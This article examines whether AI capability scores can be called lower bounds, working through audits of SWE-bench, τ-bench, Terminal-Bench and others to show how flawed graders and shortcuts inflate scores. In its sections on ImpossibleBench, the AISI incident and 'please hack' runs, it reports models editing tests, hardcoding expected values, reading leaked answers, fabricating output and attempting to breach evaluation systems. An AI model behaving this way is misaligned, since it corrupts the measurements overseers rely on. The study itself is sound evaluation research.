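# Auditing tasks and environments before calling an AI capability score a lower bound

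## What the lower-bound claim says and when it is true

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, troubleshooting a laboratory protocol or breaking into a deliberately vulnerable server, and count how many it completes. Many of these evaluations involve agents, which are models that work over many steps by running commands, editing files or browsing the web. A program called the scaffold connects the model to its tools. The AI developer Anthropic defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, a grader as the logic that scores the attempt, and a transcript as the complete record of the trial, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The score is often a pass rate, the share of tasks that the grader marks as passed.

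Developers base decisions on these scores. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. In biology, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Nobody can test that directly, so OpenAI compares scores on proxy tests with indicative cut-offs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, includes a proxy test of 322 virology questions. The cut-off is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the model scored 55.78%. It exceeded three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI treats it as High.

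### The claim and the argument for it

In the same report, OpenAI cautions that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", because further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, has nearly the same sentence. This is the one-sided error claim, which holds that a score can understate a capability but cannot overstate it.

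Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that when a system demonstrates capabilities by completing a task, this "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities". The system can do at least this much. A failure doesn't show that the capabilities are absent, because the system might have succeeded with better tools. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw). A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The first result was a case of under-elicitation, which means testing a model with prompts, tools or effort too weak to bring out what it can do.

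Later papers rely on the same idea. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) warns that even clean results give only "a lower bound on potential risks", because testers cannot always elicit a model's full capabilities. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) was calling it a "commonplace" that tests bound capability only from below, citing Barnett and Thiergart.

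Mahran also proves a version of the claim, using an "echo test" in which an evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot tell apart from that input. A model that passes on every input must draw every distinction the evaluator draws. But a system that merely copies its input also passes, and Mahran is explicit that its pass certifies nothing about competence. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound on a model's ability to tell things apart, not on its ability to do a task, which is what people take a capability score to measure.

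### Two errors in one number

Take a fixed set of tasks and sort them twice: by whether the model has the ability that each task targets, and by whether the grader marked the task as passed. Let *p* be the observed pass rate, *θ* the share of tasks within the model's ability, *u* the share within its ability that it did not pass, and *f* the share beyond its ability that it passed anyway. The passes consist of the tasks within the model's ability, less the ones it missed, plus the ones it had no business passing:

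*p* = *θ* − *u* + *f*

The error in the score, *p* − *θ*, is therefore *f* − *u*, so *p* is at most *θ* exactly when *f* is at most *u*.

Suppose a model is able to do 50 of the 100 tasks in a test. In the first run, the scaffold cuts off long instructions, so the model fails 14 of those 50. It also passes 4 tasks beyond its ability, some by guessing and some because a grader is lax. The score is 50 − 14 + 4 = 40, which is below 50, so the lower-bound claim is true. The evaluators then repair the scaffold and give the model a full command line. The model now fails only 3 of the 50 tasks it is able to do, but the command line also lets it open files that contain the expected answers, and it passes 11 tasks beyond its ability. The score is 50 − 3 + 11 = 58, which overstates the model's ability by eight tasks and so is not a lower bound. Someone who saw only the two scores could not tell which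 one was too high.

A false pass is a task marked as passed although the model did not complete it with the ability the task targets. The term *f* counts only false passes on tasks the model could not have completed with that ability. Other false passes, such as when the model copies a solution it could have written, do not push the score above *θ*. The share of tasks that are false passes is therefore an upper limit on *f*, and if there are none, *f* is zero. False passes can also occur without misbehaviour. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so a model that knew none of the answers and guessed would get 15 right on average.

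The meaning of *θ* depends on how the evaluator defines capability. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, argues that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means, and shows that different definitions lead to different readings of the same results. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability by the targets that a system can reach within given budgets of work and input. In its March 2024 guidelines, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, aimed to assess what a model could do with a plausible amount of further enhancement after training. A looser budget or more enhancement moves tasks from "beyond" to "within" and so changes *θ*, along with *u* or *f*. The identity holds under any of these definitions, provided the evaluator chooses one and uses it throughout.

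### The strict claim and the net claim

Calling a score a lower bound can mean either of two things. The strict claim is that *f* is zero, meaning the model passed no task that was beyond its ability. The score then cannot exceed *θ*, however good or bad the elicitation was. The net claim is only that *f* is smaller than *u*, so the missed tasks outweigh the undeserved passes.

An auditor can look for evidence on the strict claim by examining how the model achieved each pass. The net claim also requires a figure for *u*, which evaluators rarely have because they would need to know what the model would have done under conditions that nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart say that no principled method exists for telling whether testers have elicited a capability optimally. METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically,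 but acknowledge that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large gain within a week. Published work often lacks even the information needed to estimate *u*. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that one developer promises to "avoid underestimating" its models but offers no empirical case that its methods suffice.

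This ignorance does not support the net claim. *u* could be enormous or close to zero, so we cannot assume that it is large enough to offset *f*.

The net claim is at greater risk when scores are high, because *f* cannot exceed the score and *u* cannot exceed the share of tasks that the model failed. When GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on buffer overflows, *f* was at most 5 points, and *u* was at least 66 points if the later passes in the Naptime scaffold were genuine. The net claim was safe there by a wide margin, and it probably was for many early agent tests. If a model passes every task, *u* is zero, so a single undeserved pass makes the score too high.

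GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to historical vulnerabilities inflated the result. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to take control of the program. OpenAI reports this a few pages after stating that evaluations in general give a lower bound.

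Good elicitation therefore reduces the margin that the net claim depends on. Some corrections for under-elicitation also add to *f* directly. Because its models refuse many questions about dangerous biology, OpenAI also reports scores that count each refusal as a success. On the 60-question test, this raises GPT-6 Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, past the 80% cut-off. OpenAI correctly describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. The 90.00% therefore cannot also be a lower bound. METR's guidelines similarly let an evaluator count a run as a success if it failed for a "spurious" reason, such as a refusal or a software bug, though the evaluator may instead fix the problem and rerun the task.

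METR's 2024 guidelines also address the opposite error, a score that is too high. They have a short section on "spurious successes", such as a bug that gives a wrong solution a high mark, and on memorised answers. But evaluators are to check failures more thoroughly than successes. They read every run that fell short of the best score, while for high scores they look mainly for red flags, such as success on a very hard task. METR had reason to be cautious about discounting passes, because a developer that wanted a low score could declare many of its model's successes spurious. Evaluators may also worry less about a score that is too high because it errs on the side of safety when the question is whether to add safeguards. Such scores later lead to safeguards that the model did not warrant and trend lines that overstate progress.

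### What a confidence interval leaves out

The difference *f* − *u* is a systematic error, separate from sampling error, which is the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of tasks and trials. Sampling error can push a score either way, so even when *f* is zero, a lucky draw of tasks can put *p* above the model's true rate on tasks of that kind. NIST AI 800-3, a report by the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from generalized accuracy beyond them, according to a summary by Future Ethics. Evaluators often confuse the two and calculate their confidence intervals by a method that fits the wrong one.

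Adding tasks reduces sampling error but not systematic error. In the example above, a score of 58 out of 100 has a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%, which includes the true score of 50%. With 400 tasks of the same kind and with the same flaws, the interval narrows to about 53% to 63% and no longer includes the true score.

Real evaluations show much larger gaps than that. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating attempts were counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

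### One success and a whole score

Barnett and Thiergart's argument is about a completed task, and they treat scores differently. They say that if a system answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, evaluators can predict a similar result on other questions from that set, but performance in one context may not carry over to another.

An existence claim, such as that a model can write a working exploit, needs only one genuine success, and an expert can examine that single run in detail. False passes elsewhere in the test don't affect the claim, but if that run turns out to be false, the claim has no support left. A claim about a score ("at least 58% of tasks like these") rests on all the passes, so one bad pass among 58 moves it by only a single point, but any flaw the tasks share affects the whole score. An existence claim also doesn't establish reliability. *Data and Evaluation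 Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across related samples, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis. A single pass calls for the same caution if the claim is that the model can do such things regularly.

How the evaluator describes the ability also affects what one success shows. In the ExploitBench case, GPT-6 Astra did take control of the program. The run is sound evidence that the model can attack that version of the engine with what it knows, but no evidence that it can build an exploit from the flaw it was given.

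### Which flaws raise a score and which lower it

Barnett and Thiergart begin from a system that "successfully completes a task", but an evaluator starts with a grader's report of success. The evaluator must infer from the report that the model completed the task, and then infer from completion that the model has the target ability. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the condition each inference needs. The first needs outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the model completed the task. The second needs task validity, which means that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability.

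Each "if and only if" can fail in two directions. *From Grind to Grasp* calls a grader's test sound if every output that passes meets the goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. An unsound test raises scores and an incomplete one lowers them. Task validity can fail in the same two directions, through shortcuts (routes to a passing grade that bypass the ability) and impossible tasks. Zhu and colleagues report cases of all four failures.

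| Flaw | Condition it breaks | Effect on the score | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can pass without the ability | Task validity | Raises it, through *f* | An agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench |
| A model with the ability cannot complete the task | Task validity | Lowers it, through *u* | Rate limits on the websites in WebArena kept agents from finishing |
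| The grader passes work that misses the goal | Outcome validity | Raises it, through *f* | On 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tests with incorrect code |
| The grader fails work that meets the goal | Outcome validity | Lowers it, through *u* | Unstated assumptions about answer format understated performance by 5.3% |

The τ-bench case isolates *f* almost perfectly. The benchmark tests customer-service agents, and some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the airline's rules forbid it. The agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking unchanged, so the grader passes it. Such an agent scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. It has none of the target ability, so *θ* and *u* are both zero and its entire score is *f*.

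Leaked solutions, which a model can recall from training or find during the run, also make a task invalid. The same task can therefore be valid for a model trained before its solution appeared online and invalid for one trained afterwards.

Such flaws are common. Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into an audit tool, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent evaluations and also found models using leaked solutions and gaming graders.

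## Checking that tasks can be solved and are graded correctly

An evaluator can look for these flaws before reading any runs, by reviewing the tasks and their graders. The best-documented reviews concern SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request on the code-sharing site GitHub that developers have already resolved. The model receives the text of the request and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, which is a change to the code. The grader then runs two groups of tests that the model does not see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the patch fulfills the request. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, so it catches patches that break something else.

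### The steps of a review

Reviewers usually start by running the reference solution, which in SWE-bench is the developers' own patch. If it fails the tests, then the tests, the environment or the reference is broken. If it passes, the reviewer knows only that one solution can pass, and the tests may still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones. To check whether wrong solutions pass, the reviewer submits work that should fail, such as an empty answer or a nearly correct one. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for generating graders, reports such a test on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. On 24 of its 146 tasks, the database comparison in the official grader passed an agent that did nothing. On another 33, the grader rejected the idle agent but accepted a nearly correct attempt.

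The expected answer can be wrong. In a τ²-bench case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost. The remaining ones cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The grader failed it because the reply did not contain "1628".

Next, people who have not seen the solution attempt the task. For *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how well agents operate individual parts of a screen interface, human annotators recorded themselves doing the tasks and found none that were broken or ambiguous. A human success proves that a task is solvable, but a failure may just mean that the task is hard. Neither result shows whether the grader would pass bad work. Human attempts also become expensive when a task takes hours. The developers who screened SWE-bench for OpenAI estimated how long each fix would take without writing the fixes.

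Reviewers then compare the prompt with the hidden tests and ask whether a competent person could have known about each thing the tests check. In one SWE-bench task, the prompt describes a function in the scikit-learn library that ignores a setting called "copy", but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning in exact words that the developers only settled on in a later discussion. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison by imagining five experienced developers who are given only the prompt, and asking whether most of them would produce something the tests accept. This checks for ambiguity rather than difficulty, so a clear task still counts as sound even if most developers would find it very hard.

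Reviewers disagree, so a review needs several of them and a rule for combining their labels. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review in which three developers labelled each task and the most severe label counted, so any one of them could remove a task. OpenAI accepted that this would throw out some sound tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Five engineers judged each task from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before seeing any automated analysis, and they passed disagreements and doubtful cases on for further review.

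### Which way each flaw moves the score

The SWE-bench Pro audit sorts flaws into four kinds, three of which lower scores. *Overly strict tests* enforce details that the prompt doesn't give. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function called "get_annotation". The prompt never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another one fails. An *underspecified prompt* leaves out something the tests require. The prompt for a task on the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but the tests cover three. A *misleading prompt* suggests the wrong behavior. In one formatting task, the prompt's examples show one leading space, but the tests require two. In each case good work fails, which adds to *u*, the missed tasks.

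*Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix passes. This adds to *f*, the undeserved passes, and is the only one of the four flaws that directly threatens a lower-bound claim.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench to test model autonomy for its safety framework and concluded that the benchmark underestimated models. In 2024 it had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task. They rated on a scale from 0 to 3 whether the request was underspecified and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified requests and 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. From these it chose the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the harder ones as it could. The best score for GPT-4o rose from 16% on the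 original set to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

Both rated questions concern flaws that lower scores. A reviewer who noticed that a test was easy to game could report this only in a free-text box for other problems. For tasks labeled "Verified", reviewers had therefore checked whether good work could pass much more thoroughly than whether bad work would fail.

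By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. At least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for things the prompt left out, and 5.1% had other problems.

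That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of a benchmark that had already passed a review where any one of three developers could veto a task. If no honest solution could pass those 82, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

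The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. Those tasks account for most of the passes in any high score. OpenAI's breakdown also had no category for tests that check too little.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The pass rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

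An automated filter first checked the prompts, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and searched the surrounding code for conventions that might resolve an ambiguity. They repeated this several times before a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, the panels of five engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

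The two paths differed most over low-coverage tests, the one flaw that inflates scores. The agent-assisted path put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in that category, and the engineers put 9.4% (about 69 tasks) there. The engineers found more than twice as many tasks with this flaw, but only a quarter more broken tasks overall. Lax tests are easier to overlook, probably because they produce only a pass, while a strict test that rejects a reasonable patch also produces an error message explaining the rejection. Neither percentage is an estimate of *f*, because a lax test only makes a false pass possible, and the model may still have written the complete solution.

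The remaining 445 tasks, 61% of the benchmark, got no deeper review. The two paths measure how often flagged tasks were flawed (70% by one, 87% by the other) but not how many flawed tasks the filter missed. OpenAI could have estimated that by mixing a random sample of unflagged tasks into the engineers' queue. Lax tests are a particular concern because the filter's evidence included traces of failed attempts, and a lax test produces few of those.

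Other audits have covered the whole set. The blog post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the benchmark and gives the best evidence on what a single pass misses. In the first pass, an AI agent compared every task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, checking, among other things, for changed behaviour that no test exercises. In the second, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and an AI judge attributed each failure to the model or to the task. The second pass flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the first had missed, bringing the total to 200. After repairs and removals, 642 of the 731 tasks remained. Some of the 445 tasks that OpenAI did not flag are therefore probably flawed. But the second pass looked only at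 failures, so it gives little evidence of how many more lax tests there are.

### Audits by AI agents

Reviews by human experts take months, and most benchmarks never get one, so several groups have automated the comparison of a task's parts. *AgentSuite* presents COBA (component-based benchmark auditing), which treats a task as four connected parts: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules. It uses fixed rules and a language model to look for mismatches between them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that each part can look reasonable in isolation. Wang and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The model must provide a way to send keystrokes to an emulated computer by program, and the test sends them through a socket at one particular file path. The request and the test are both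 fair on their own, but the model is never told the path.

In the largest audit of this kind, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for around 60 cents each. The agent reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. The agent's misses are harder to measure, but it found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed in their benchmark. One problem it missed was a set of leftover installation files that made cheating possible.

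Wang and colleagues then removed the flagged tasks and recalculated the published scores. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which they plot in percentage points. The top entry's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2% to 90.8%, or to 84.1% when they removed only tasks with major flaws.

Removing tasks raises the average whenever the removed tasks have a lower pass rate than the rest. The rise could mean that many of the removed tasks rejected good work, but it could also mean that the auditor tended to flag hard tasks. Wang and colleagues also checked whether an auditor who sees the runs simply flags whatever the agents failed, and found that agents had passed a fair number of the flagged tasks. A model that passes a task with a serious flaw may have guessed the missing requirement, remembered the original fix or benefited from a lax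 test, and the chart of these passes does not separate them by cause.

The rubric is also more likely to catch flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them. It lists tests that accept trivially wrong solutions, but it counts a task as flawed only if a competent reader could not tell from the prompt what passing requires. The five-developer question doesn't expose lax tests either, since all five developers would pass.

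### Auditing failures and auditing successes

Many audits examine only failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI judges read every run, and two groups of people reviewed all the cases on which the judges disagreed and a sample of the rest. The paper concluded that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong, because the agent had done the task in 16 runs and the task was broken in 7. The authors note that the audit cannot estimate how many successes were false, since every run was a recorded failure. The same limit applies to OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with.

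The identity *p* = *θ* − *u* + *f* gives the consequence. An audit of failures finds and removes cases of *u*. If it finds all of them, what remains is

*p* = *θ* + *f*

and the score can err only upwards, which is the reverse of the one-sided error claim. Suppose a model can do 70 of 100 tasks, loses 15 of them to strict tests and gains 10 others from lax ones. Its score is 65, a valid lower bound. Repair the strict tests and leave the lax ones alone, and it scores 80. The benchmark is now fairer to the model, and its score is no longer a lower bound.

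It is understandable that evaluators start with failures, because developers have more reason to complain when a correct patch fails than when an incomplete one passes. Public reports reflect this difference. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks in SWE-bench Pro and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow. Auditors can find a different balance when they deliberately submit bad work. *Veritas* reports both overly strict and overly lenient grading across the official graders of six benchmarks, with leniency more common.

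In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) audited successes on SWE-bench Verified, whereas OpenAI had audited failures. The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The researchers used a language model to write new tests for code that the patches affected but no test exercised. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added further tests to catch any that the strengthened suite still accepted. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average, and the leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. The researchers could strengthen a similar share of the tests in a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a much harder benchmark for the agents of the time, so difficult tasks can also have weak tests.

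This figure is also uncertain, because the new tests can be too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found 53 where a new test was tied to the behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, but borderline cases remain. Their leading example is a task about passing a database password to another program, where 25 patches fail because they don't convert a password that isn't text. The request, as they summarise it, does not mention such passwords, so a reviewer might well object that this test is too strict.

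The number of false passes auditors find also depends on how thoroughly they check. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to write extra tests and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Of the 584 passing patches on those tasks, 92 were wrong. Yu and colleagues later strengthened the tests for half the benchmark. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) applied a stricter standard, whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch, and found that roughly half of the passing patches did not meet it.

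*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to limit the risk of overcorrection. Its auditors examined a set of training tasks and backed each alleged false pass with a counterexample. They turned the counterexamples into new tests, and kept a test only if the reference patch and every patch not under suspicion passed it. Two authors, who did not know the verdicts, then checked 15 of the alleged false passes. One judged 10 of the patches incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect. Even with these precautions, roughly a quarter of the alleged false passes may have been correct patches.

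The two audits of SWE-bench Verified cover different models and dates, so their results can't simply be subtracted, but the corrections are similar in size. Correcting for the flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit would raise a model's score by at most about 16 points, while the stronger tests lowered scores by nearly 15. Anyone who had seen only OpenAI's audit would have concluded that scores on this benchmark were far too low.

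### Unsolvable tasks as a test for false passes

A benchmark task that no honest solution can pass is defective, but it is useful for detecting false passes, because any pass on it must be false. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such tasks deliberately by having a language model alter the tests in SWE-bench Verified tasks so that they contradicted the request. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different results from the same input. The instructions told the models being tested to follow the request, leave the tests alone, and stop and report if a test was flawed.

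GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Some models edited the tests despite the instruction. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the value needed to pass, or that counted calls to a function and changed the function's output on the second. In one case GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text.

These rates don't estimate *f* for SWE-bench itself, because the models could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, whereas the standard benchmark hides the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, though the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. On impossible versions of shorter programming puzzles, where the models had no tools, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. To estimate *f* for a particular benchmark, an evaluator therefore has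 to plant impossible tasks in that benchmark and give the models the same tools and access as on the real tasks.

The tasks also have to be truly impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran the original patch and an empty patch against every altered SWE-bench task and discarded any task that either patch could pass. This removed 8.8% of the one-off versions and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. Without that check, some honest passes would have looked like cheating. A reviewer's opinion that a task is impossible is weaker evidence, but it can still be useful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for the finished software. A model that remembers the fix can meet requirements that the prompt leaves out, so these tasks can produce false passes as well as lower the scores of models working from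 the prompt.

Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity evaluation so that no legitimate approach could succeed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model under test kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to get into the systems that ran the evaluation, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. If it had, the results might have recorded a pass on a task that no honest run could solve.

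## Searching a test environment for shortcuts before the run

Even when a task is solvable and its tests are sound, an agent may be able to pass without solving it. An agent with a command line can open files, change settings, start programs and often use the internet. Reviewing the prompts and tests doesn't cover all of that, so evaluators also search the environment before they test a model. They list what the agent can read, write and reach. They then run agents that make no real attempt, followed by an agent told to pass without solving anything. They fix whatever that agent exploited and repeat the search.

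### What the agent can read, write and reach

The most obvious danger is that the agent can read the answer. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide based on reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich warns that an agent can generally read anything a task's author copies into the environment while building it. KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors, left correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them.

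Zhu and colleagues report that case and two others, one involving files the agent could write to and one involving a server it could reach. SWE-Lancer, a test of building software features, kept its test files in a password-protected archive, but agents could still overwrite them and score 100%. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web applications. In one of its attacks, the agent must make the application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether anything had contacted that server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves from the same network. Zhu and colleagues suspected a fault because agents consistently passed this attack in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10% after the fix.

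Another CVE-Bench grader searched the database log for a command typical of one attack without checking that it had run, which inflated results by 32.5%. Together, the repairs cut the benchmark's overestimate by 33 percentage points.

These repairs followed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items, according to the summary *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Under the items on task validity, developers should clear leftover data between tasks, isolate the agent from the answers, freeze the environment at release and look for odd patterns in pilot runs. For instance, agents that succeed only on the difficult tasks may be using a shortcut. The seven benchmarks that failed on task validity had shortcuts or impossible tasks, so we can't tell from the count how many of them overstate ability.

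Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, sorted past incidents into eight classes of weakness.

| Weakness | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can get at the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or text that the agent supplied |
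| Prompt injection | A language model does the grading and may follow instructions in the agent's answer |
| Weak string matching | The grader looks for a short string that a long or vague answer may happen to contain |
| Gaps in grading logic | The grader checks an easier property than the one the task asks for |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on a log or result that the agent could have written |
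| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require |

Reviewers disagree about the last class. Wang, Li and colleagues advise against giving agents administrator rights by default. Bercovich prefers unrestricted access, because struggling with permissions makes a task hard in an uninteresting way. Restrictions may well reduce *f*, the undeserved passes, but increase *u*, the missed tasks. Terminal-Bench 3.0 avoids much of this trade-off by running the agent in one container (an isolated software environment) and the grader in another. The agent keeps its tools, and only the files it produces go to the grader. This separation doesn't help if the grader accepts a file with nothing useful in it.

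### Agents that do nothing or answer at random

The simplest test for shortcuts is to run an agent that does nothing. One such agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run satisfies the official grader on 5 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that dumps the whole database into its reply. It passes another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, where the grader only checks that certain text appears somewhere in the answer.

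Some benchmarks now require this test. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, a maintainer reviews a Terminal-Bench 3.0 task only after the environment builds, the reference solution passes and doing nothing fails.

When the agent chooses among a few responses, a script that answers at random is a more informative check than one that gives no answers. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through interactive behavioural experiments, has a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. After a first run, *CogArena* tightened, dropped or replaced four of the response patterns it scored, because random keys produced them too easily. In the next run, which had 100 sessions, the script still scored 0.184 on one of the benchmark's levels because a few statistical tests come out positive by chance. A model's score on that level means little unless it is well above 0.184.

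A do-nothing score can't simply be subtracted from a model's score. An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the τ-bench airline tasks, less than the idle agent, so it must have failed some tasks it could have passed by doing nothing. It may have passed other such tasks by correctly recognising that the request was impossible.

### Agents with instructions to cheat

Idle and random agents find only the shortcuts that take no effort. To find the rest, evaluators tell a capable agent to pass without doing the task, which Bercovich calls a "please hack" run. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), Bercovich, Segal and colleagues did this for 1,860 command-line tasks from five sets. They ran more than 40,000 trials, picked the 395 tasks on which an agent seemed to have cheated successfully, and tried again to cheat on those. They confirmed shortcuts in 331 tasks, including 14 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.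 A later paper from the same group gives these counts as 323 and 13.

The most common method was a hollow implementation, which passes the tests but contains no real logic. It appeared in 2,243 of the 3,632 successful hacks. Fabricated output was second, at 1,071.

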